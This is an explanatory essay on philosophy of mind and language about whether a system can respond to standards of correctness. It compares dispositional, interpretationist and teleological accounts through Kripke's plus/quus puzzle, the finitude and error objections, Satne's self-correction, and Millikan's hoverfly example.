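# Can a system respond to standards of correctness? Dispositional and interpretationist accounts

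## What is the difference between meeting a standard and responding to one?

A standard of correctness determines whether a performance is right or wrong. It might be a rule of arithmetic, the meaning of a word, or the concept someone uses to sort objects. A pocket calculator meets a standard when it gives a correct sum, and a parrot can learn to meet one by naming an object's colour correctly. Philosophers of mind and language have long disputed what more a system needs in order to respond to the standard itself, so that it can make a mistake, notice it, and correct it. The dispute bears on any claim that something understands a word or has a concept, because having a concept seems to include being able to misapply it.

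Much of the modern discussion starts from the remarks on rule-following in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) and Saul Kripke's 1982 book about them. Of the two kinds of theory most relevant here, dispositional accounts look for the standard in what a system is inclined to do and what causes those inclinations, while interpretationist accounts look for it in how an interpreter can best make sense of the system as a thinker.

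### What a standard settles

Suppose someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), which describes the same relation of accord between words and things. If a speaker means blue by "blue", the word applies correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. The relation also holds for states of mind. Someone who intends to see a play on Wednesday but stays at home marking logic exams has not acted in accord with the intention.

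Whether something is correct in this sense is a separate question from whether it is good, useful or required by duty. A shopkeeper who deliberately adds up a poor customer's bill too low may have done something kind, but the total is still wrong. An engineer who takes pi as 3 for a rough estimate has used a wrong value and may lose nothing by it, and a burglar can do arithmetic correctly. Hannah Ginsborg (2011) argues in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* that a person can have a good reason to use a word incorrectly. In her thin sense of "ought", how one ought to use a word depends on which uses are correct, not on what one has reason to do.

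According to Papineau (1999), the weightier "ought" in "one ought to judge truly" is a moral one if truth is a morally valuable end. If a person merely wants to get at the truth, the "ought" is advice about how to get what she wants. Either way, the reason for avoiding a false judgement could change or disappear while the judgement stayed just as false.

Some philosophers think that meaning something by a word brings obligations or permissions about how to use it, not just conditions for applying it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vigorous debate over this view, with Daniel Whiting among its defenders and Anandi Hattiangadi among its critics. Most participants accept at least that meaningful words have conditions of correct application, which is enough to raise the question of how anything can respond to those conditions.

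### Conforming and responding

A working calculator shows 181 for 57 + 124. It conforms to the rules of addition because it behaves as they require, whether or not the rules play any part in its behaviour. If a fault stops the circuit from carrying tens, the display shows 171 instead. That answer is wrong by the rules of addition, and the owner may well throw the calculator away, but nothing inside the machine detects the error, and it will show 171 every time someone enters the sum. The standard did have an influence earlier, when engineers designed and tested the circuit, but it was the engineers who checked the outputs against arithmetic.

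To respond to a standard is to behave differently depending on whether something is right or wrong by that standard. For example, a child doing addition might write 171, recheck the right-hand column, see that seven and four make eleven, and change the 7 to an 8. What she does next depends on whether her answer is right. If she had written 181, the same check would have led her to keep it.

Conforming to a standard and responding to it can each occur without the other. The working calculator conforms to the rules of addition, apparently without responding to them. The child who has written the wrong answer, 171, and begun to doubt it is responding to those rules but has not yet conformed to them.

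A parrot that has learned to say "green" when its trainer shows it something green, and at no other time, is harder to classify. The difference between right and wrong answers certainly affected what the bird learned to do. But the trainer judged which answers were right, and the parrot, let us suppose, only received a seed or no seed. One could say that the parrot responded to the standard through the trainer, or that it responded to seeds, which happened to come when its answers met the standard. Ginsborg compares such a parrot with a child who takes her own answer to fit the occasion. It is disputed whether this is a further difference or only a more refined form of what the parrot does.

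Wittgenstein imagines someone watching a game whose rules nobody has written down, and asks how that person could tell the players' mistakes from correct play. He answers that the players' behaviour shows characteristic signs. We could recognise someone correcting a slip of the tongue, for example, without knowing their language. These signs are good but incomplete evidence. A child may hesitate because the teacher coughed, and a nervous child may rub out right answers as readily as wrong ones, so the observer needs to see whether corrections follow errors over a series of cases. Even then, the signs suggest only that the players are responding to some standard. They don't establish which standard it is or what makes it the one that applies to them.

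### Mistakes in adding, and not adding at all

A wrong answer can come from using a concept badly or from not using it. Glenda Satne (2014) distinguishes the two in *Interaction and self-correction*. In her example of a misapplication, or conceptual mistake, John has been adding correctly and suddenly says that 57 + 124 = 171. In her example of an absence of application, John does not know how to reply when asked for the sum of two numbers, and he answers at random or shrugs.

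Only the first case is a mistake in adding. Satne argues that the concept of addition is relevant to how John carries out the performance in that case, but plays no part in explaining what he does in the second. John could get 171 by adding 7 and 4, writing down the 1 and forgetting to carry the ten. If John did this, explaining why he said 171, and not 9 or 4,000, requires mentioning addition. The correct sums he did beforehand are further evidence that he was adding. A random answer can't be explained this way. If John had happened to guess 181, he would have conformed to the rules of addition without adding.

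On Satne's account, the shrugging John has not made a mistake, even though a teacher would give him no marks. She acknowledges in a note that people sometimes fault his performance because he should have been adding, but she thinks they mean that he should have known the concept. Their complaint is that he failed to apply it, not that he applied it wrongly.

The two cases are far apart, but many real cases fall between them. Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to copy out the numbers from 0 upwards. If the pupil writes figures at random, communication stops there. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are almost tempted to say that he "has understood wrong". But Wittgenstein denies that there is a sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. Since we call something a misapplication partly because it shows a pattern, we should expect the boundary between misapplication and absence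 of application to be blurred too. The boundary between day and night is also blurred, so blurring alone does not undermine the distinction.

A teacher might try to wean the orderly pupil from his way of copying as from a bad habit. But Wittgenstein suggests that the teacher might also accept it and teach the usual way as a variant of it. It would then no longer be obvious that the pupil was making mistakes, since he may have been doing something else correctly.

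Satne uses the distinction to test theories. Suppose that, on a given theory, John's answer of 171 could equally well be a misapplication of the concept of addition or no application of it at all. That theory doesn't distinguish between his having the concept and his lacking it, so it hasn't explained what it is for him to have it.

### The three parts of self-correction

Satne holds that being competent with a concept involves being able to tell correct uses from incorrect ones and being willing to give up a use one recognises as incorrect. She divides the resulting activity, self-correction, into performing, evaluating the performance, and modifying it accordingly. The child does this by writing 171, finding the 7 wrong, and changing it to an 8.

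Evaluating work and modifying it can occur separately. A bored child may see that her answer, 171, is wrong and hand it in anyway, so she has evaluated her work without modifying it. Another child changes whatever he has written each time the teacher walks past, without evaluating it.

Few people dispute the first and third parts, taken as bare behaviour, since a film of the child at her desk would show both. Machines can produce similar sequences. When a phone keyboard turns "teh" into "the", it compares a string of letters with stored words and replaces it. The hard question is whether that comparison is an evaluation or just one more event in a chain that people have arranged so that its output matches correct spelling. The same question applies to the child. Something happened in her between the first answer and the second, and a theory has to explain what made it an assessment of the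 sum and not merely a second reaction set off by the first.

The dispute between dispositional and interpretationist theories is mainly about evaluating. According to Satne, dispositional theories model evaluating on performing, while interpretationist theories make evaluating central and build it into the standpoint of an interpreter.

### Two accounts and a dilemma

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. On a dispositional account, having a concept means having the right dispositions. Satne calls such accounts "causalist" and formulates them as follows: John is competent with a concept if and only if, in suitable conditions, he is disposed to apply it to a thing just when it is true of that thing. The suitable conditions include working attention and memory and, for a concept such as green, decent light. On this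 account, a mistake occurs when one of those conditions fails, as when John is tired and forgets to carry when adding. The approach is appealing because it works with causes, which the natural sciences use everywhere, and adds no special ingredient to separate thinkers from the rest of nature.

Interpretationist accounts begin with one person trying to make sense of another. The interpreter assumes that John lives in the same world as she does and has mostly true beliefs about it, and she looks for beliefs, desires and meanings that would make his conduct reasonable as a whole. Satne draws her version mainly from Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to develop the view. Roughly, John has a concept if he applies it only where the interpreter would apply it, or would have applied it if her beliefs had differed slightly to match his. A mistake is then a local disagreement against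 a background of agreement. For example, John says 171 where the interpreter gets 181, but everything else he does makes sense if he is adding. This approach doesn't require finding an extra item in John's head that is his concept of addition, and the interpreter uses her own standard from the start.

Critics say the first approach cannot account for the standard itself. Suppose John says that 5 + 6 = 12. He may be adding incorrectly, or he may be performing some other operation correctly, and his dispositions are the same either way. To count the answer as a mistake, the theorist has to specify the conditions in which John answers correctly, and Satne argues that nobody can do this without already assuming that addition is the concept in question. Kripke's book contains the best-known argument of this type, about whether a person has meant "plus" or a deviant operation, "quus". Dispositionalists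 disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jared Warren that defines normal conditions by such things as sobriety and a clear head, without mentioning what the person means.

The objection to the second approach is that it presupposes the kind of thought it should explain. An interpreter who attributes a mistake to John must already have the concepts of belief and error. She needs articulated propositional thought, which is thought whose content can be stated in a sentence and used in reasoning. If an account starts there, it is unclear how an infant could learn to think this way, or how creatures that do could have evolved from creatures that did not. Satne calls this sort of failure an explanatory gap. But Claudine Verheggen, who builds on Davidson's work, argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can explain how standards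 of correctness arise without presupposing a commitment to them. If she is right, an account's failure to do so is not a special fault.

Satne thinks both charges succeed, and she uses them to specify an intermediate kind of behaviour. Unlike mere causal reactions, this behaviour is sensitive to right and wrong, but it does not require the creature to be capable of articulated thought yet.

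## Can facts about what a system would do settle what is correct for it?

The objection that dispositional accounts leave out the standard of correctness goes back to Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke did not fully endorse the book's argument or claim that it was exactly Wittgenstein's. He described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). The argument applies to any word or rule, but its main example is addition.

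### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, and a low one keeps the example short. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "+" she has always meant a different operation, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, the answer in keeping with her past usage is 5.

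Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but he asks which fact about Jones makes it false. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, so on the usual reading the puzzle isn't about what she can find out. Jones might say that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "plus". The argument also applies to the present, because if nothing made it true that Jones meant plus yesterday, nothing of the same kind makes it true that she means plus today.

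Jones's past sums don't include 68 + 57, but she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and this disposition looks like the missing fact. Kripke attacks a simple version of this theory, which Paul Boghossian (2015) states roughly as follows in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*: Jones means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numerals, she is disposed to reply with the numeral for the sum of the numbers they stand for when asked for that sum.

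Dispositionalism comes in several strengths. On the strongest version, "Jones means plus" is synonymous with some description of her dispositions. On a more cautious version, meaning plus is the same property as having certain dispositions, even though the words differ in meaning, just as water is the same stuff as H2O. The weakest version is supervenience, on which two people can't differ in what they mean without differing in some disposition. Not all of Kripke's objections apply to the weaker versions.

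### Numbers too large to add

The finitude objection starts from the fact that some numerals are so long that Jones would die of old age before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers with numerals that long. Jones's dispositions then fit both functions equally well, because she has no disposition to give either answer where the functions differ.

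Simon Blackburn gave an early reply in *The individual strikes back* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that ordinary finite things have unlimited dispositions. A glass is disposed to break at infinitely many places and times, even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Jones may likewise have an extended disposition to give the sum of two gigantic numbers, which is the answer she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses.

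Boghossian accepts the point about the glass but denies that it applies to Jones. We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones answering the question, we have to give her a vastly larger brain and longer life. Kripke had said that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, and that she might go mad or start quadding. Boghossian adds that it wouldn't matter if we did know, because the theory has to explain what Jones means with the powers she actually has. Similarly, a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give the actual tortoise a disposition to overtake hares.

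C. B. Martin and John Heil try to separate the procedure from the limits on its use. On their view, Jones is ready now to treat any two numbers in the same way, and she lacks only the capacity to take in the long ones. Boghossian compares this with a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a table of instructions fixes the function computed, whatever the length of the tape. If part of Jones's brain contained the instructions for adding, her short life would be no reason to doubt that she was adding.

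But a physical mechanism doesn't itself show which instructions it follows. Boghossian borrows Edward Stabler's example of a wire that carries electrical pulses. If i pulses go in, i pulses come out, so the wire seems to compute the function that returns whatever number it receives. Suppose the wire burns out after 57 pulses. We could say that it computed that function until it broke, or that it was computing a function that returns every number below 58 and turns the rest into 0, and that burning out was part of its normal operation. Engineers know which description to use because they know what the wire was for. Kripke had made the same point about machines in general, that whether a melted wire is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. That answer works for a calculator but not for Jones, unless somebody's intentions fix what her brain is for, and intentions are among the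 things the theory is meant to explain.

Jared Warren, whose 2020 defence of dispositionalism has dominated recent discussion, tries to do without an idealised Jones. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains the idea with column addition. Jones may have no disposition to answer 1,091 + 2,906 straight off, but she is disposed to add the 1 and the 6, then the 9 and the 0, and so on until she has written 3,997. With gigantic numbers she would never finish, but she is still disposed to add each pair of digits. Warren calls the whole set of these dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum.

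Guardo finds this proposal promising, and it does avoid the tortoise. Jones has every disposition in the set now, and none of them is a disposition to write 5 when a numeral gets too long. But the proposal doesn't explain why we should treat Jones's death in the middle of the sum as an interruption rather than, like the burnt wire, as the way her procedure ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren concedes that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error.

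Boghossian concludes from the finitude objection that if natural facts alone fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. He thinks the argument also counts against supervenience, because two people could share all their dispositions while one meant plus and the other meant a function that differs from plus only beyond the reach of those dispositions. Even if the objection succeeds, a dispositionalist could accept some indeterminacy about sums that nobody will ever do. The answer to 68 + 57 would still be 125 on every remaining candidate function, and Jones could still get it wrong. The error objection, by contrast, concerns sums that people actually do.

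### Smith never carries

When someone asks Smith for 19 + 19, she adds the 9s to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets to carry the 1, adds the 1s to get 2, and answers 28. She does this with every sum that requires carrying. We want to say that she is adding badly. But on the simple theory she means whatever function her dispositions fit, and they fit addition with the carrying left out. For that function 28 is the correct answer, so Smith has made no mistake.

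The usual repair is to count only the dispositions people have in suitable conditions, which the theorist must specify without mentioning meaning. Kripke replied that Smith might still fail to carry when she is well rested and in a pleasant, uncluttered room. Boghossian adds that good conditions for us may be bad for other creatures. Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug from *Star Wars*, might add best with harsh lighting, noise and no sleep. If meaning addition were simply being disposed to give sums in a quiet room, Jabba could not mean addition.

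A theorist can avoid the problem Jabba raises by letting the conditions vary with the creature, as Warren's definition of a normal situation in effect does. A situation is normal for Jones if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. On Warren's account, Jones means addition if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable in normal situations. The disposition is general if it shows itself in the overwhelming majority of those situations, and stable if the share of deviant answers approaches zero as she keeps rechecking the sum.

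This works well for an occasional slip. If Jones forgets to carry in the seventeenth column of a long sum, she has made a mistake, because in normal situations she reliably carries there. But it gives no grounds for saying that Smith, who fails to carry even in normal situations, is making a mistake. Warren could accept this result and say that Smith means something other than addition by "+". Whether that is absurd depends on what else she does. If she has always taken 28 eggs to be the right number when she buys 19 and then 19 more, and she never notices anything wrong when she looks in the box, it is not obvious that she is trying to add.

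According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henry Jackman holds that Kripke's objections work only against an atomistic dispositionalism, on which a single disposition to use a word gives the word its meaning. On a holistic version, all of a person's dispositions together determine what she means. If Smith writes 28 but counts 38 eggs in the box, and complains when someone has packed only 28, Smith might still mean addition.

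The holistic version makes the error problem less severe, because other behaviour of Smith's can conflict with her written answers. But it does not obviously help with finitude, since Kripke's premise was that the totality of a person's dispositions is finite. The theorist also needs a principle for deciding which of the conflicting dispositions count as errors. If that principle is to choose the meanings that make the best sense of Smith as a whole, holism comes much closer to interpretationism.

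### What makes normal conditions the right ones?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general doubt about Warren's use of "normal". Suppose Jones reliably answers with the sum in normal situations. She might mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some function like quus and be answering incorrectly. For the theory to work, normal conditions must rule out the second possibility for every such function. The entry expresses doubt that a list of factors such as sobriety and fresh air could do this, unless it also included the condition that Jones means addition.

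This objection assumes that a clear-headed Jones could reliably give sums while meaning quus. Warren denies that this is possible, because on his theory meaning addition just is having the right sort of disposition. Nobody objects to identifying water with H2O on the ground that H2O might turn out not to be water. The objection is better taken as a request for a reason to believe that meaning addition is having such a disposition.

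In what he calls the privilege argument, Guardo asks why some of a speaker's dispositions, and not others, should fix what her words mean. Suppose Jones is disposed to say 125 when sober and 5 when drunk. She has both dispositions now, so why should the sober one fix what "+" means? The dispositionalist can't answer that it gives the right result, because the theory was meant to explain what makes a result right. Suppose Warren has shown that, if sober and stable dispositions fix meaning, our words mean roughly what we thought they did. Guardo argues that this doesn't show that such dispositions do fix meaning.

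Guardo uses a comparison from neuroscience to answer the suspicion that he asks more of dispositionalism than we ask of other theories. Researchers who locate general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, in the neocortex cite patients with brain damage and brain scans, and they sketch how activity in those areas could lead someone to recall the fact. A dispositionalist would similarly have to show how being sober and consistent makes an answer correct and not merely typical. Warren goes some way towards this by appealing to the circumstances in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved, which brings in biological function as well as disposition.

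In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) attacks the stability condition with a variation on quus. Suppose someone asks Jones for 68 + 57 over and over, and she says 125 each time. Now define temporal quaddition as the operation that follows quus on every prime-numbered attempt (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and plus on all the others. Jones's answers conflict with temporal quaddition only on the prime-numbered attempts. These make up 25% of the first 100 attempts, 16.8% of the first 1,000 and about 7.8% of the first million, and the share keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's test, then, Jones's disposition is stable for temporal quaddition as well as for addition.

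An obvious answer is that addition fits better, since it agrees with all of Jones's answers and not just nearly all. But if the theory always chose the function with the best fit, nobody would ever make a mistake. For any record of answers, slips included, there is some function that fits it exactly. To count a slip as a slip, the theorist has to prefer a simple function with a few exceptions to a complicated function with none, and that preference is not one of Jones's dispositions. (David Lewis made a preference of this kind, for more natural properties, part of an interpretationist theory.)

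Berg thinks that Warren has misunderstood the error problem. Warren tries only to screen out as many errors as possible, and he admits that some may still occur in normal situations. For Berg, the problem is to say what makes something an error. Berg argues that if Jones can err even in the conditions that are supposed to fix her meaning, then something other than her dispositions in those conditions makes her answer wrong. This does not follow if a theory requires agreement only in the overwhelming majority of cases, because such a theory can count an occasional exception as an error by comparison with the rest. The argument is better when the errors are regular, as Smith's are, because then there is no correct majority to compare them with.

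### Would and should

Suppose a dispositionalist solved both problems and found a disposition of Jones's that matched addition for every pair of numbers. Kripke would still object that the disposition showed only what Jones will say. He writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." If Jones means addition and intends to keep to that meaning, she should say 125, even if tiredness or a bad habit leads her to say something else.

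The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls the standard argument that meaning is normative the simple argument. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green. The conclusion is that a speaker ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. Hardly anyone disputes the premise, but the inference is harder to accept. On one reading, it would oblige us to call every green thing in the universe "green", which is impossible, and philosophers usually hold that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Whiting defends a more modest version, on which meaning gives us permission to apply words correctly and an obligation not to apply them incorrectly, though other considerations can override both.

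Critics such as Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the inference. They hold that correctness conditions sort the uses of a word into correct and incorrect, but do not require anyone to produce uses of either kind. Berg describes Hattiangadi's distinction between the normative proper and the merely norm-relative. On this distinction, meaning is norm-relative because it gives a standard that uses can meet or fail to meet, but the standard does not prescribe anything.

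If they are right, the version of Kripke's objection that relies on an obligation to speak correctly fails. Boghossian argues that it may fail even if they are wrong. A utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in its promoting happiness, while admitting that "good" and "promotes happiness" express different concepts. Similarly, meaning addition by "plus" could consist in having certain dispositions, even if the concept of meaning were normative and the concept of a disposition were not.

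The finitude and error objections do not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Boghossian notes that, for the error objection, making a mistake can simply be applying a word to something outside its extension, the set of things it is true of. Smith's 28 is not the sum of 19 and 19, whether or not she has any duty to get her sums right. The dispositionalist has to explain why the sum is the standard for Smith's answer, and that question contains no "ought". In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, Boghossian treats "normativity" here as little more than a new label for the familiar fact that a word's meaning fixes its correct use. Guardo's privilege argument is also unaffected. He says that it needs at most a hypothetical "ought", about how to use a word if one wants to tell the truth, and that he can state it without any "ought".

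Boghossian gives another argument that does not rely on meaning being normative. Suppose Jones looks at 68 + 57, feels ready to say 125, and keeps quiet. Part of the explanation for her readiness is that she means plus by "+". But if meaning plus just were being disposed to give such answers, the disposition would have to explain itself. A dispositionalist might reply that Jones's general disposition to give sums explains her particular readiness to say 125, as a person's bad temper explains why she is about to snap at a waiter. This reply works only if the general disposition is more than the collection of particular ones, perhaps because a single brain state underlies them all. In that case, it is the brain state that explains her readiness. Boghossian directs the argument at theories that identify meaning with dispositions, and it does not count against the weaker claim that meaning supervenes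 on dispositions.

Another version of the normativity objection concerns guidance rather than obligation. When Jones works out a sum, what she means by "+" seems to guide her and give her a reason for her answer. According to the objection, a disposition only determines what she will do. In an earlier paper, *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo develops this into a formal argument. On this argument, whatever sets the standard for a speaker's use of a sentence must be able to motivate that use, so she must be able to know of it without inference. But nobody knows without inference about dispositions that have never been manifested, and every dispositional theory relies on some of those.

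How much this objection proves depends on what the theory is about. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, finds it convincing for language, because people speak intentionally and for reasons. He denies that it applies to the mind's most basic representations, because intentional action already presupposes representation, so not all representing can be something we do intentionally under the guidance of a meaning. Most current dispositionalists, he observes, are trying to explain the content of thoughts, not the meaning of words. They can set aside the demand for guidance, though they still face the problems of finitude and error. Ginsborg keeps dispositions but adds the speaker's own sense that her response is appropriate, partly to distinguish people from automata.

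### Errors, other concepts and no concept

To solve Kripke's error problem, a theory must distinguish using one concept wrongly from using another correctly. Satne argues that a dispositional theory also can't distinguish misapplying a concept, as when John answers 171 after a run of correct sums, from not applying one at all, as when he guesses at random.

Her own examples don't establish this against Warren's theory. The John who slips has a general and stable disposition to give sums, which the John who guesses lacks. We can describe this difference by comparing their answers with the sums, without first deciding what either of them means. But John's mistake is isolated, and the charge is much harder to answer when a person's whole pattern of use is mistaken or confused.

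Berg has an example of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Berg's speaker can't tell them apart either, but she knows that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. If she calls both kinds of tree "elms", Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means elm or beech, and so that she is right every time. If she instead uses "elm" and "beech" for both kinds with no pattern, none of her dispositions is general, and the theory implies that she means nothing by either word. Berg thinks that in both cases she understands the words well enough to misapply them. If so, Warren's theory wrongly counts her mistakes as correct uses of another concept in the first case, and as no application of a concept in the second.

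A dispositionalist can point out that the speaker has other dispositions. For example, she would defer to a forester who told her that the tree is a beech. Berg does not deny this, but he objects that the standard then comes from outside the speaker, and someone has to explain how the forester's community came to have one.

Smith's case suggests that a person's own dispositions to correct herself might set the standard for her answers. Suppose she writes 28 as the sum of 19 and 19, then checks by counting beads, gets 38, and crosses out the 28. She is disposed both to make the error and to remove it, and anyone watching would say that the crossing-out shows what she was trying to do. But a child who has learned a bad rule may cross out right answers just as firmly. The dispositionalist still has to explain why Smith's disposition to revise should set the standard for her disposition to answer,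 since both are things she is inclined to do.

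## Can a built-in check or a biological function supply the standard?

Smith is inclined to write 28 and also inclined to cross it out. A dispositionalist might say that the mechanism that checks his sums sets the standard for the one that produces them. Another proposal is that these mechanisms have functions, as the heart has the function of pumping blood, and that a mistake is a failure to perform a function. Both proposals go beyond the simple theory that Kripke attacked.

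### When the check itself is wrong

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C but its sensor reads three degrees too high. It turns off the heating when the room reaches 17°C, and the people in the room complain that it has got the temperature wrong. But we could also say that it successfully keeps the room at 17°C, or the sensor's reading at 20. Nothing inside the device makes the complaint more correct than the other two descriptions. The complaint is justified because the owners wanted a room at 20°C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example of a thermometer. The height of its mercury depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so people could also use it as a pressure gauge. Which of the two it measures depends on its function.

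A bottling machine can come closer to self-correction. Suppose it fills a bottle, weighs the contents, compares the weight with a stored target of 500 grams, and adjusts how long the valve stays open next time. If the scale reads 20 grams light, the machine registers 480 grams for a bottle that contains 500, pours for longer, and settles at 520. The check then causes the machine to overfill bottles it had been filling correctly.

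An engineer could add a second scale, but if the two disagreed, the machine would need another rule for which reading to use. A corrupted target is a deeper problem, because the machine has no other target to compare it with. If the stored number changes from 500 to 510, the machine will fill every bottle to 510 grams and detect no error. We call the number wrong because the bottle is labeled 500 grams and the manufacturer wants the contents to match.

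People also miscorrect themselves. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Millikan (1990) says she often does this when adding long columns of figures, so she denies that dispositions to self-correct can rescue the dispositional account.

### Satne's regress

In *Interaction and self-correction*, Satne considers the idea that people have second-order dispositions that evaluate what their first-order dispositions produce. She argues that if these second-order dispositions are fallible and learned, learning them requires dispositions of a still higher order, and so on without end. Otherwise, they are a special kind of disposition that the theory leaves unexplained.

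This dilemma overlooks checks that are fallible but unlearned. For example, a rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later avoid food that tastes the same. The rat inherits this mechanism, which can go wrong, and it is easy to see how it could evolve. An inherited mechanism could also train a learned one. A child might learn to check sums by counting beads because she has an inborn sensitivity to mismatches, and the regress would stop at that sensitivity.

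Satne asks whether the unlearned dispositions could be causal. She answers that they apparently could not, if the theory is to avoid its earlier difficulties, mainly that the same reactions fit several different concepts. So the regress argument against the proposal also needs the claim that this indeterminacy returns at the level of the check. The bottling machine supports that claim, because we know exactly how its comparator works but can't tell from its workings alone whether 510 is a wrong target or a new one.

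Satne also objects that John may be unable to discover the lapse of attention that caused his mistake, which leaves it unclear how he could correct himself on the simple causal account. A built-in check does help here, because it only has to detect the wrong answer and doesn't have to identify the cause. A child can find that 171 is wrong without knowing that she was tired when she wrote it.

Satne also objects that the causal account has only one basic kind of mechanism, and so can't distinguish artefacts from creatures that correct themselves. But causal mechanisms can be organised in very different ways. The thermostat only switches the heating on and off, while the bottling machine changes how it will perform next time. The more serious difficulty is explaining why one outcome counts as correct without appealing to an owner or designer.

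### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan looks for that reason in evolutionary history. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot for much of the day and darts after passing females. The biologists Collett and Land found that he doesn't steer towards the female. He turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will intercept her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at a distance of about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these constants, geometry determines how far he has to turn:

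turn = angle of the image from the centre of his retina − 1/10 of the image's angular velocity ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the sum is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130° in the opposite direction. Millikan calls the rule behind this calculation the proximal hoverfly rule, because it concerns what happens at the surface of his body. Following it is a means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it."

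The hoverfly almost certainly doesn't calculate any of this. But male hoverflies have the mechanism today partly because conforming to the rule helped their ancestors mate, and for Millikan this makes conforming to it one of their biological purposes. Purposes differ from dispositions. A blind male isn't disposed to conform to the rule, but conforming to it is still one of his purposes. A healthy male is disposed to be squashed when someone steps on him, but that isn't one of his purposes. If the wind happens to turn a male to the correct angle, he conforms to the rule only by accident.

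Millikan's account also deals with rules like quus. Suppose all normal males have a blind spot for images that move at between 500° and 510° per second, and stay put when one appears. Their dispositions then fit a "quoverfly" rule, which is the hoverfly rule with an exception for those speeds. But staying put never helped an ancestor to mate, so a male who ignores a female at 505° per second is failing to follow the hoverfly rule rather than following the quoverfly rule. Millikan can therefore count a response as an error even if every healthy member of the species responds that way. This is an advantage over Warren's dispositional theory, which could not count Smith's regular failure to carry as a mistake.

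If instead no female in history ever passed at those speeds, both rules fit every successful chase. Millikan replies that the quoverfly rule's exception doesn't help explain those successes, just as her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. She admits that this reply assumes an objective difference between natural and artificial properties, since otherwise we could not say that the quoverfly rule is the one with something added.

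Nobody inherits a rule for using "+", so Millikan also has to explain learned purposes. Her example is the rat, which inherits a way of learning what not to eat. If a rat falls ill after eating soap, it acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. Similarly, Millikan thinks what Jones means by "plus" depends on both Jones's training in arithmetic and inherited ways of forming concepts.

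Millikan does not say what these inherited ways of forming concepts are, and leaves that to psychologists. For the hoverfly, she can state the rule and show why it is a better candidate than rival rules. For addition, she only gives reasons to expect that a similar explanation exists. Suppose a bad teacher has trained Smith never to carry. Smith may have acquired the purpose of adding, which she does badly, or the purpose of doing what the teacher taught her, which she does well. Without an account of how people form such concepts, we can't determine from Millikan's theory which purpose Smith has.

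### Dogs, lookalikes and frog food

In 1986, Fred Dretske, another early defender of functional theories, worked on a different problem, how a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that he started from indication, a reliable connection between a state and what it is a sign of. A state can't indicate something that isn't there, so indication leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, since things sometimes fail to perform their functions.

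His test case was an ocean bacterium that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside it respond to magnetic north and direct it down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up and dies. This looks like a natural mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But their function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and the bacterium was just unlucky.

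Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it could learn to find low oxygen by light, by temperature, and by any number of other signs, there would be no fixed list of signs that its inner state could represent instead. Philosophers dispute whether this solution works. It also seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, and by 1988 Dretske no longer seemed to treat learning as a general requirement.

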